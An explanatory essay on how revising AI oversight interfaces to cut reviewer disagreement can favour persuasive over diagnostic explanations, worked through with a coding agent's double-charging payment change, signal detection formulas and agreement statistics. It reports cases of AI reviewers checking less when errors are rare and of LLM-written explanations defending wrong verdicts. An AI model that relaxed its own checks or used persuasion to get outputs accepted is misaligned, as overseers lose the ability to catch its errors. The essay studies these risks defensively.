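# Tuning AI Oversight Tools on Human Disagreement

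## How oversight tools are revised, and why that might matter

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the power to accept, correct or reject an AI system's output. For example, a doctor may do this with a diagnosis that software suggests, or a programmer may do it with code that software has written. This person is called the overseer, or reviewer. Overseers usually see the output through an oversight interface, which is everything on the screen that helps them judge it, including explanations, summaries, warnings, dashboards and review comments.

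The interface matters a great deal for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, because the overseer often sees the work only after it is finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "trace" for what such systems show: planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, references and screenshots. In the paper's account, a trace works if people can use it to find errors accurately and without needless effort. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it automatically.

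When toolmakers revise these interfaces, they need a way to tell which version is better. One easily measured signal is how often reviewers disagree with the AI. A team that uses this signal to guide revisions may unintentionally produce an interface that is good at getting outputs accepted but no better, or even worse, at helping people judge them.

### A reviewer, a code change and an explanation

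For example, an AI agent might write code and submit it as a pull request, a set of changes that someone must approve before it joins the project's main code. The agent attaches a written explanation, and a programmer reads both before approving or rejecting the changes.

When reviewing a human colleague's pull request, a reviewer can also consider the colleague's record, familiarity with that part of the code, and responses to questions. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners, that these cues weaken when the author is an agent. Asked what would be sufficient evidence for approval, 55.2% of respondents named their own reasoning through critical cases when the author was an AI, compared with 28.5% when it was a person. The agent's explanation is the most readily available starting point for that reasoning.

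Suppose the code belongs to an online shop, and the agent has changed the payment system to try again when the bank's server does not answer in time. The explanation reads: "Adds up to three retries when a payment request times out. All existing tests pass." The idea is sensible and the tests do pass. But sometimes the bank has already taken the money and only its reply was lost, so the new code charges the customer twice. A reviewer who works through that case will reject the change, but one who just reads the explanation and checks the test results may well approve it.

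Approving it would be overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the word refers to behaviour, not a feeling of trust, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with security holes despite knowing enough to do otherwise. A common cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny of what they produce. With automation bias, the reviewer may never think of the missing reply because nothing on the page brings it up, or may think of it and then drop the doubt because the explanation sounds confident.

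The opposite mistake, rejecting a change that is fine, also has a downside. Reviewers should practice what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, which means telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A reviewer who approves everything or rejects everything fails to do this.

### The revision loop

The team behind the review page releases a first version and logs what reviewers do. After a few weeks, it calculates the disagreement rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers reject or change, which might be 30%.

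The team then reads through some of the rejections and treats them as signs of friction or confusion. Most of the argument depends on this step. One reviewer asked a question already answered in the explanation's fourth paragraph. Another sent a change back because the layout made the test results hard to find. So the team moves the summary to the top, puts the tests beside it and cuts a rambling caveat near the end. It shows the new page to some reviewers while the rest keep the old one. Reviewers with the new page reject 22 in 100 changes. The team keeps that version and repeats the process.

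Revising tools this way is reasonable. Needless rejections waste everyone's time, and some rejections do come from a badly organised page. Most engineering gets done by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. A better layout can also spare reviewers effort. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) raises this possibility about the structure of agents' written descriptions, but warns that tidy descriptions may simply come with simpler changes or better code.

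But suppose the caveat the team cut was "Not tested for payments where the bank's reply goes missing." Without it, fewer reviewers would think of the double charge, fewer would reject the change, and the disagreement rate would fall. The log would look the same if the rate had fallen because of a clearer layout. Other records of reviewers' behaviour are ambiguous in the same way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that a quick approval might reflect confidence or a superficial review, and that sparse comments might reflect trust or inattention.

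The loop can also occur with a careful team, and each edit may be a sincere attempt to make the page clearer. It requires only a rule for which edits are kept, and here edits are kept when they lead to fewer rejections.

### Disagreement with the AI and disagreement among reviewers

"Disagreement" here can mean that a reviewer rejects the agent's code, or that one reviewer approves code that another rejects. These call for different responses. The disagreement rate counts only rejections and changes of the AI's output, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would agree with each other.

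Reviewers often disagree for reasons that have little to do with the page they are reading. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners what they do when some uncertainty about a change remains, and 43.9% would block approval if an AI wrote the change, compared with 19.4% if a human did. Two competent people with the same doubt about a change could therefore easily reach opposite verdicts. One person's standards can also shift. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that people's idea of a correct result was often subjective and changed as the agent worked through the task.

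When reviewers disagree, a team can learn that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. If two people judge the same output and only one rejects it, at least one of them has made a mistake or the standard is unclear. Article 14 takes a similar approach to remote biometric identification, requiring, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

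A persuasive page undermines this check as well, because reviewers who have read the same convincing explanation are not really independent. Persuasiveness here means how much a presentation increases reviewers' acceptance of an output, whether or not the output is right. If the explanation of the payment change convinces everyone who reads it, reviewers will agree with the agent and with each other even though the customers will still pay twice.

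### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of the one that matters. Here, the quantity that matters is how well reviewers judge the code, which is hard to measure because it requires knowing which changes were wrong. Rejections are easy to count, so the team uses a low disagreement rate as its proxy.

Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen next: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised this wording. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so a team that selects hard on height gets very tall players whose ability is much less exceptional than their height.

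A proxy can also fail because it correlates with the goal without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, length will correlate with quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. The same can happen on a review page. Careful code often comes with many tests, so a long list of passing tests may be a fair sign of quality, but displaying the list more prominently doesn't improve the code.

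The damage varies, though, and sometimes there is hardly any. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy between the two, and ask what happens to G as one demands ever higher values of M. They distinguish four outcomes:

- No Goodhart effect: M stays informative and G climbs to its maximum.
- Benign: among the highest scorers M no longer correlates with G, but G still climbs to its maximum.
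- Weak: G remains below some ceiling short of its maximum.
- Strong: G sinks to its minimum.

The outcome depends on how often the discrepancy ξ takes extreme values compared with the goal G, and on how the two are related. For the review page, G is how well reviewers judge when using a given version, M is the team's score for having few rejections, and ξ includes any increase in that score that comes from persuading reviewers. Knowing that the disagreement rate is a proxy is therefore not enough to determine how much harm comes from using it.

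The best-known case of selecting on human approval in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate highly. The revision loop similarly makes changes until human approval goes up. In RLHF an algorithm changes the model itself, while in the revision loop a few employees change the wording and layout of a page by hand.

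### The argument in five premises

The worry about tuning on disagreement can now be put more exactly.

1. Toolmakers revise oversight interfaces by disagreement rates. Between two versions, they keep the one with fewer rejections.
2. Disagreement can fall without better judgement. Reviewers may stop rejecting good outputs, which is a gain, or stop rejecting bad ones, which is a loss, and the rate is lower either way.
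3. More convincing presentations are among the changes that teams try, and they lower disagreement. Selection can only keep what somebody has put forward, so the argument needs persuasive versions to turn up among the candidates.
4. The selection is strong enough to matter. Selection pressure is how strongly a process of trying versions and keeping the best scorer favours a given trait. It could be real and still too weak to do noticeable harm.
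5. Nothing else in the process reveals the loss. No other figure that the team looks at would show that reviewers had begun to miss more errors.

If all five hold, the loop favours versions that convince reviewers over versions that help them judge correctly. At worst, reviewers catch fewer errors with the final page than they did with the first, while the team's chart shows steady improvement.

A toolmaker might object that the disagreement rate is one of many metrics and that no decision rests on it alone. Someone else might say that the most convincing explanation of good code is usually honest and clear, so making explanations more persuasive would mostly make them more helpful too. One could also doubt that a team exerts much optimization pressure by comparing half a dozen page designs a year, whereas RLHF adjusts a model over many small steps.

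The premise that nothing else reveals the loss seems especially open to doubt in software, where mistakes often become visible. Customers who pay twice will complain, and the complaint will probably lead an engineer to the retry code. It is much less certain to lead anyone to the sentence that a designer cut from the review page four months earlier, and only that discovery would correct the loop. A team can also look for the loss deliberately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues revised their interface over three user studies and checked whether participants found the agent's errors, which is the measurement the loop above lacks.

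### Why the pressure is hidden

It seems fair to call this pressure towards persuasion hidden, because nobody in the story is trying to persuade. The designers want clarity and the managers want less wasted time. Everyone on the team would sincerely deny that the page was built to talk reviewers into approving code. But the rule for deciding which versions to keep favors convincing ones, though nobody designed it to.

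In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the underlying asymmetry between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob find out whether he should vote for Alice can't do this, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. Christiano's list of such contrasts begins with persuading a person versus helping that person work out what is true. The number of rejections is also easy to measure.

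This can happen without training any model. The agent that writes the payment code can stay the same through every version of the page. Christiano makes a related point about a different danger, AI systems that seek influence, when he says that the trial and error may be a training algorithm or engineers tweaking and optimising by hand. The argument doesn't depend on it, but a company could also train the model that writes the explanations on reviewers' approvals, which would be very close to RLHF.

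In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, describes a software executive who worries about errors and pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on the dashboard. The developers respond by making the software fail silently. Customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time, because problems that don't reach the dashboard don't get fixed. Wentworth adds that this can happen without anyone hiding problems on purpose, because selection pressure is enough. The executive's mistake was to reward a drop in the signal the company used to detect problems. A reviewer's rejection is also such a signal, and the revision loop rewards fewer rejections.

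## What a disagreement rate measures

The argument's second premise is that disagreement can fall without judgement improving. Some arithmetic supports this premise and shows how much information the disagreement rate loses by counting justified and mistaken rejections together.

### The formula

Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. Let h be the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and let f be the mistaken-objection rate, the share of correct outputs that they reject. Rejected errors then make up e·h of all outputs, and rejected good work makes up (1 − e)·f. The disagreement rate D is the sum:

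D = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests, with the prevalence of a disease in place of e. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to solve it for the true rate, which in the notation used here gives e = (D − f)/(h − f). In their example, 5.3% of pregnant participants in an East African health survey tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The corrected figure is very uncertain because the data on the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

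The correction requires knowing h and f. Without them, the same observed rate could come from many combinations of agent and reviewer error. If reviewers reject 30% of an agent's code changes, the agent might be wrong 30% of the time and the reviewers always right, or every change might be good and the reviewers might be wrongly rejecting 30% of them.

Under the formula, if the AI is wrong 15% of the time, lowering the mistaken-objection rate by ten points lowers D by 8.5 points, as it should. But raising the detection rate by ten points raises D by 1.5 points, so a page whose only effect is to help reviewers catch more errors gets a worse score.

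When errors are rare, most rejections are mistaken objections, so D can seem like a sensible measure of friction, but it hardly changes with the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors and reject 10% of good outputs. D is then 11%. If the reviewers stopped catching errors, D would fall to 9.8%, a change that a team could easily attribute to chance.

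Reviewers who accept everything get a disagreement rate of zero, the best possible score. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a similar result from an automatic gate meant to stop bad versions of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. It could fail a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A separate AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but those notes had no effect on the gate. A human reviewer's doubts could go unrecorded in the same way if the page offered only "approve" and "reject" buttons.

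### A worked example

Suppose 15% of the coding agent's changes are wrong, and the team is comparing two new review pages with the current one. Version A has a smoother, more confident explanation, and reviewers object less often to both good and bad changes. Version B opens with the cases the agent didn't test, such as a lost reply from the bank. Reviewers catch more errors with it and object to good changes as often as they do with the current page.

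| | Detection rate | Mistaken-objection rate | Disagreement rate | Errors accepted per 100 outputs | Good outputs rejected per 100 outputs | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 17.5% | 6 | 8.5 | 85.5% |
| Version A | 40% | 5% | 10.25% | 9 | 4.25 | 86.75% |
| Version B | 80% | 10% | 20.5% | 3 | 8.5 | 88.5% |

The revision loop keeps version A, which raises accepted errors from 6 to 9 per 100 outputs, and rejects version B, which would have cut them to 3. This happens in a single comparison, before any repeated selection.

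A team that knew the AI's error rate, e, could compare it with the disagreement rate, D. Perfect reviewers would reject every wrong output and nothing else, so D would equal e. If D is lower than e, reviewers are missing errors that make up at least e − D of all outputs. Under version A, that is at least 4.75 in every 100, whatever caused the fall in D. But a team that knew the error rate would already know much of what it was using the disagreement rate to find out.

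A careful team might also check accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. Accuracy rises slightly under version A, because 4.25 fewer mistaken objections outweigh 3 more accepted errors. But accuracy is a weak check when most outputs are right. Someone who approved every change without reading it would be correct 85% of the time, only half a point less than reviewers with the original page. Accuracy ranks version B highest, but the team has already dropped B for its high disagreement rate. If the team then compares A with the original page, both accuracy and the disagreement rate have improved.

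Auditing the rejections wouldn't distinguish version A from version B either. About 51% of rejected changes were wrong with the original page, and 58.5% were wrong with either version. The difference between A and B is among the changes that reviewers approved, which an audit of rejections doesn't cover.

Version A makes 4.25 fewer mistaken objections than the original but accepts 3 more errors, so it is worse overall if an accepted error does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a mistaken objection. For payment code, where a mistaken objection might waste an hour and an accepted error might charge thousands of customers twice, the ratio is surely much higher than that.

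### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a general theory of telling signals from noise, can describe what happened to the reviewers under version A. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

Imagine that every code change leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong changes usually cause more doubt than good ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects a change when the doubt passes a certain level, called the response threshold or criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are. If the amounts of doubt in each group follow bell curves of the same width, the formulas are:

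d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is the threshold. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at separating good from bad, and a higher c means the reviewer needs more doubt before rejecting anything.

The original page has a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. Version A has a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.95, so it mainly raises the threshold, with some loss of sensitivity. If reviewers had kept their original sensitivity and only raised the threshold until they rejected 5% of good changes, they would have caught about 46% of errors instead of 40%. Version B raises d′ to 2.12 and lowers c to 0.22.

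Sensitivity improves when reviewers get evidence about whether this change is right, such as a test of the lost-reply case, or when they learn more about payment systems. The threshold responds to other factors. The observer can adjust it to the payoffs for different outcomes, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes in its summary of the theory. A manager who complains about slow reviews could therefore raise the threshold without changing the page reviewers see, and a confident tone could also raise it.

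Interface design can move the threshold without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help. Others saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives. One group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between these designs. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold close to that of the group with no help.

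Knowing more about the task raised people's sensitivity in this experiment but did not affect their threshold, so expertise may offer little protection against a design that shifts the threshold. This was the threshold for saying "the theme is there", not for accepting the AI's advice. The experiment therefore shows that a design can change which mistakes people make while accuracy stays about the same, but it doesn't show that recommendations make people accept more AI errors.

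A higher threshold can be appropriate, because the best level depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. If 15% of changes are wrong, and accepting a wrong change is as harmful as rejecting a good one, a reviewer should reject a change only when the evidence is at least 5.7 times as likely to come from a wrong change as from a good one (0.85 divided by 0.15). If accepting a wrong change is ten times as harmful, the figure drops to 0.57. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the related point that a general tendency to accept advice improves people's results when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can hurt them when it is less accurate.

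A more persuasive page could, by luck, correct reviewers who were too suspicious. But nothing makes the revision loop stop there. Raising the reviewers' threshold for disagreeing keeps lowering the disagreement rate even after the threshold has passed its best level, until they accept everything.

### When a lower rate is good news

There are also perfectly good reasons for the disagreement rate to fall. Starting from the original page, here are three changes that each bring it from 17.5% to 13%:

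| What changed | Disagreement rate | Errors accepted per 100 outputs | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's error rate fell from 15% to 6% | 13% | 2.4 | 88.2% |
| The mistaken-objection rate fell from 10% to 4.7% | 13% | 6 | 90% |
| The detection rate fell from 60% to 30% | 13% | 10.5 | 81% |

A team can't tell these apart from the disagreement rate alone. It also needs some cases where it already knows the right answer.

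If only mistaken objections fall, reviewers waste less time and miss no more errors than before. In one experiment with AI overseers, mistaken objections changed largely on their own. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers varied how much the recommending assistant wrote about the checks it claimed to have done. The overseers caught at least 99% of errors at every level of detail, and their sensitivity hardly changed, but they mistakenly objected to 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one.

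When each customer review was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described, every overseer made mistaken objections less often, with one overseer's rate falling from 96% to 65%. A team that tuned this interface on disagreement would have added the labels and shortened the accounts, and it would probably have been right to do so. Chen and colleagues estimate that the detailed account would be worth its extra false alarms only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

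This result depended on the errors being easy to catch. The customer review that exposed the mistake was always on the screen, so detection had little room to fall. The double charge in the payment code is harder to catch because nothing on the page mentions the lost reply. Chen and colleagues did not test human overseers, and they leave open whether a detailed account could hide an error of that kind.

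An improvement in the AI itself is also good news, but reviewers may respond by checking less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that checked company financial figures in AI-written drafts. When 2% of drafts contained an error, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. It seemed to miss errors through lack of effort, since whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it fixed the figure. Human reviewers may behave differently.

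If reviewers relaxed as the AI improved, part of the benefit would disappear. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 15% to 6%, as in the table, but the detection rate also drops from 60% to 20%. Reviewers would then accept 4.8 errors per 100 outputs, compared with 2.4 if they had stayed alert. The disagreement rate would be 10.6% instead of 13%, which would look even better.

Comparing two disagreement rates is safe only if the reviewers' own error rates stayed the same or someone measured how they changed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) raises the same problem for language models that grade other models' answers. It uses the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers, which would give a score of 30% to a model that got everything wrong. Some reported advances may come from differences between graders.

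### Agreement among reviewers

Reviewers can agree with each other often and still catch few errors. Two reviewers who accept everything agree on every wrong change. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 60% of errors, both will reject a given wrong change 36% of the time and both will accept it 16% of the time, so they agree on 52% of wrong changes. Agreement also doesn't rise steadily with skill, because two independent reviewers who each catch only 40% of errors agree on 52% of wrong changes too.

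Across all outputs, good and bad, pairs of independent reviewers would agree 77.5% of the time with the original page, 84.7% with version A and 79.9% with version B. So a team selecting for raw agreement would choose A again.

Cohen's kappa, a better statistic, puts the three versions in this example in the right order. It measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, given how often each reviewer rejects. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa is 0.38 for version B, 0.22 for the original page and 0.17 for version A. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to such statistics, warns that the raw percentage overestimates reliability, but also notes that kappa can be unstable when reviewers differ in how readily they reject.

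But the calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If a persuasive explanation leads both reviewers to overlook the same errors, kappa goes up. Two reviewers who always reach the same verdict have a kappa of 1, whether they catch every error or only one in ten.

People who label data for AI systems face the same problem. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that agreement between labellers can be evidence of reliability (the measurement gives the same result when repeated) but not of validity (the result is correct), because labellers may all misread a concept in the same way or share a flawed assumption.

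Disagreement between reviewers can also help catch errors. Suppose a team takes a second look at any change that at least one of two independent reviewers rejects. If each reviewer rejects 60% of wrong changes and 10% of good ones, the team will recheck 84% of wrong changes and 19% of good ones, compared with 60% and 10% if there is only one reviewer.

### Revising an interface to raise agreement

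Revising instructions until people agree is standard practice in data labelling. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends further rounds of revision until agreement is satisfactory, generally a kappa of at least 0.8.

Clarifying the labelling rules often fixes a real problem. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three people looked for enthymemes, which are arguments that leave part of their reasoning unstated. At first they agreed hardly more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.018. The researchers then required labellers to break arguments into propositions, and later defined more clearly which content counted as controversial. By the third set of texts, alpha had reached 0.454. It seems likely that the labellers had been answering somewhat different questions,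 and that the clearer rules brought them closer to the same one.

Code review has similar ambiguities. Rahman and colleagues found that practitioners differ on whether to block a change when some uncertainty remains. If the page said "reject any payment change that nobody has tested for lost replies", reviewers would agree more often and catch more errors.

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) studied how well the language model GPT-3 could explain answers to common-sense questions and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Paid raters judged whether each explanation was factual, grammatical, informative and acceptable overall. The researchers went through three or four versions of the questions and screen design until they had "optimized agreement rates as much as possible". They also discarded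 a rater's work if it was unreasonably fast or if removing it substantially improved alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, and then had the items rated again.

Annotators still disagreed after these revisions. For GPT-3's explanations, alpha on overall acceptability was 0.28 for the common-sense questions and 0.52 for the sentence pairs. Alpha on whether an explanation added anything new was close to zero for both.

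More important here, Wiegreffe and colleagues showed raters the correct answer, hid the alternatives for the common-sense questions, and told raters to treat the answer as correct even if they disagreed. This was sensible, because in their own trials the researchers had struggled to judge an explanation fairly when they disputed the answer. But an overseer's main job is to decide whether the answer is right, and these raters couldn't do that. On the common-sense questions, the explanations' average acceptability was the same whether or not GPT-3 could answer the question correctly on its own. The researchers concluded that the explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use, meaning that they did not reliably reflect what produced the model's answers.

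This tool was meant for rating explanations, not for helping people catch errors, but it is still a reminder that agreement on one question can be poor evidence about another. A team could get near-perfect agreement on its review page by replacing "Is this change safe?" with "Do all the tests pass?". Reviewers would answer consistently, but the change would still charge customers twice. *Counting on Consensus* makes the general point that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement.

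Removing people to raise agreement carries a similar risk. The enthymeme project dropped one labeller, but only after a review found lapses, particularly towards the end of sets of texts, which suggested fatigue. A rule based on agreement alone could remove the wrong person. If two reviewers accept everything and a third catches 80% of errors, dropping the third raises agreement to 100%, but the remaining reviewers catch no errors.

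## Convincing explanations and accurate ones

In the worked example, version A had a smoother, more confident explanation, and reviewers objected less often to both good and bad code. The argument's third premise is that teams will try versions like this and that they will lower disagreement. How worrying this is depends on what makes an explanation convincing and whether convincing explanations also tend to be accurate.

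### Faithful, plausible and diagnostic

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a common test for explanations that mark the most important words in a text. The tester deletes those words and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the words probably weren't important to the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation always simplifies the process it describes, so they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is.

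An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a person. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. Some call it persuasiveness, but that word is better kept for an explanation's effect on what people accept.

Explanations are diagnostic if they raise acceptance of right outputs more than acceptance of wrong ones. In the notation used earlier, reviewers accept a share 1 − f of right outputs and 1 − h of wrong ones, so the gap is h − f. The gap was 50 percentage points with the original review page, 35 with version A and 70 with version B. Version B's explanations are therefore diagnostic compared with the original page, while version A's narrowed the gap. The gap is a rough measure because it can also change when reviewers only shift their threshold for accepting outputs. Sensitivity (d′) avoids that problem and gives the same ranking here.

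A single explanation can be faithful or plausible, but only a set of explanations can be diagnostic, and measuring this requires knowing which outputs were wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends examining people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. Even separate figures can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6% when explanations were added, and the rate at which people overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the paper warns against concluding from this that the explanations were diagnostic, because their effect on acceptance did not differ reliably between correct and wrong advice.

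An explanation can consist entirely of true statements and still leave out the real reason for the output. For example, "all existing tests pass" is true of the payment code, whatever led the agent to write it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the coding agent's explanation is a complete and faithful account of its work. The agent found the time-out, looked at how the shop's shipping software handles retries, copied that pattern and ran the tests. The explanation would probably reassure a reviewer because it describes careful work. But it doesn't mention that the bank's reply could be lost, because the agent never considered that. A reviewer who looks for missing steps could find the gap, while one who reads for signs of care will be more inclined to approve code that can charge a customer twice.

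Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, but users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and so make better decisions. These explanations are diagnostic without being faithful, so Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating better decisions as evidence of faithfulness.

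Nobody would build that system deliberately, but a weaker version could easily arise by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that users benefit from any correlation between how plausible a model's explanations look and how often the model is right. If an agent's explanations tend to be muddled when its code is wrong, reviewers can treat a muddled explanation as a warning. A team that polishes every explanation makes them easier to read but removes that warning.

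The third case is a persuasive explanation of good code. Suppose the agent had given each payment a number that lets the bank recognise and ignore duplicates. A convincing explanation would then be harmless and save everyone an hour. But the effect on the tool as a whole depends on why the explanation was convincing. A confident tone would lower the disagreement rate on this code, but it would also lower it on the version that charges twice. A test showing that the customer pays once when the reply goes missing would lower it only on the good code, because the faulty version would fail the test.

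### What people's ratings reward

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows. For example, if the format is a decision tree with fewer than ten levels, the descriptive explanation is the tree of that size that best reproduces the model's behaviour. A persuasive explanation matches the model less closely in order to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or limits.

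This broad use of "persuasive" includes cutting a tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can follow it, which is often sensible. Herman is concerned about researchers judging explanations by how well people understand and trust them. People tend to prefer explanations that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, then past some point an explanation scores better by matching the mistake. A reviewer who assumes that a bank never takes money before replying may well find the payment explanation clearer because it rests on the same assumption.

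Herman expects publication to make this worse. Researchers publish the methods that score best and others copy them, so a field can drift towards explanations that suit human habits without anyone noticing which features earned the scores. This resembles the revision loop, with journals in place of a product team. Herman argues for this but reports no data.

One proposed remedy is to split the work into two steps. Researchers would first build the most faithful explanation they can and check it against the model by calculation, without human ratings. They would then adapt it for readers, so that anyone could see how much less accurate the adapted version is.

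Jacovi and Goldberg give another reason to keep human ratings out of the first step. People can't tell by reading whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than one that looks doubtful, because the judge may mistake it for the model's real reasoning.

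*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives some support to these worries. The researchers asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Highlighting on each graph was supposed to show which stretch the AI had used. Its overlap with the true stretch was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then made 20 predictions without feedback.

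People predicted less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% faithful than when they were 100% faithful, so faithfulness mattered. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and even with perfect highlighting only some participants did much better than chance. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked how well they predicted only when the explanations were fully correct. Asking users whether an explanation helped may therefore give toolmakers a usable answer only when the explanation is faithful. The analysis of these ratings was exploratory, and the task was deliberately artificial.

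### Explaining a wrong verdict

Making explanations more convincing would do little harm if people could usually tell when an explanation was defending a wrong output. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can, using news headlines. The 589 participants each rated 20 true or false headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating a headline, they saw an AI's verdict on it and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it written by the language model GPT-3.

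The model had no plan to deceive, although the researchers call its wrong verdicts and the reasons for them "deceptive". They prompted it to complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines, and kept the better results. An honest error with a fluent justification would look the same to a reader. The experiment therefore varied whether explanations supported a true or a false conclusion, but not how faithful they were, since none of them reported how an AI had reached a verdict.

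The paper's regression gives these average ratings after the AI's verdict:

| What participants saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Explanations of right verdicts moved ratings towards the verdict by 0.07 points for false headlines and 0.15 for true ones. Explanations of wrong verdicts moved them towards the verdict by 0.25 points in both cases. Explanations therefore made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, and more so when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what would help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. People who saw wrong verdicts with explanations believed false headlines slightly more than true ones.

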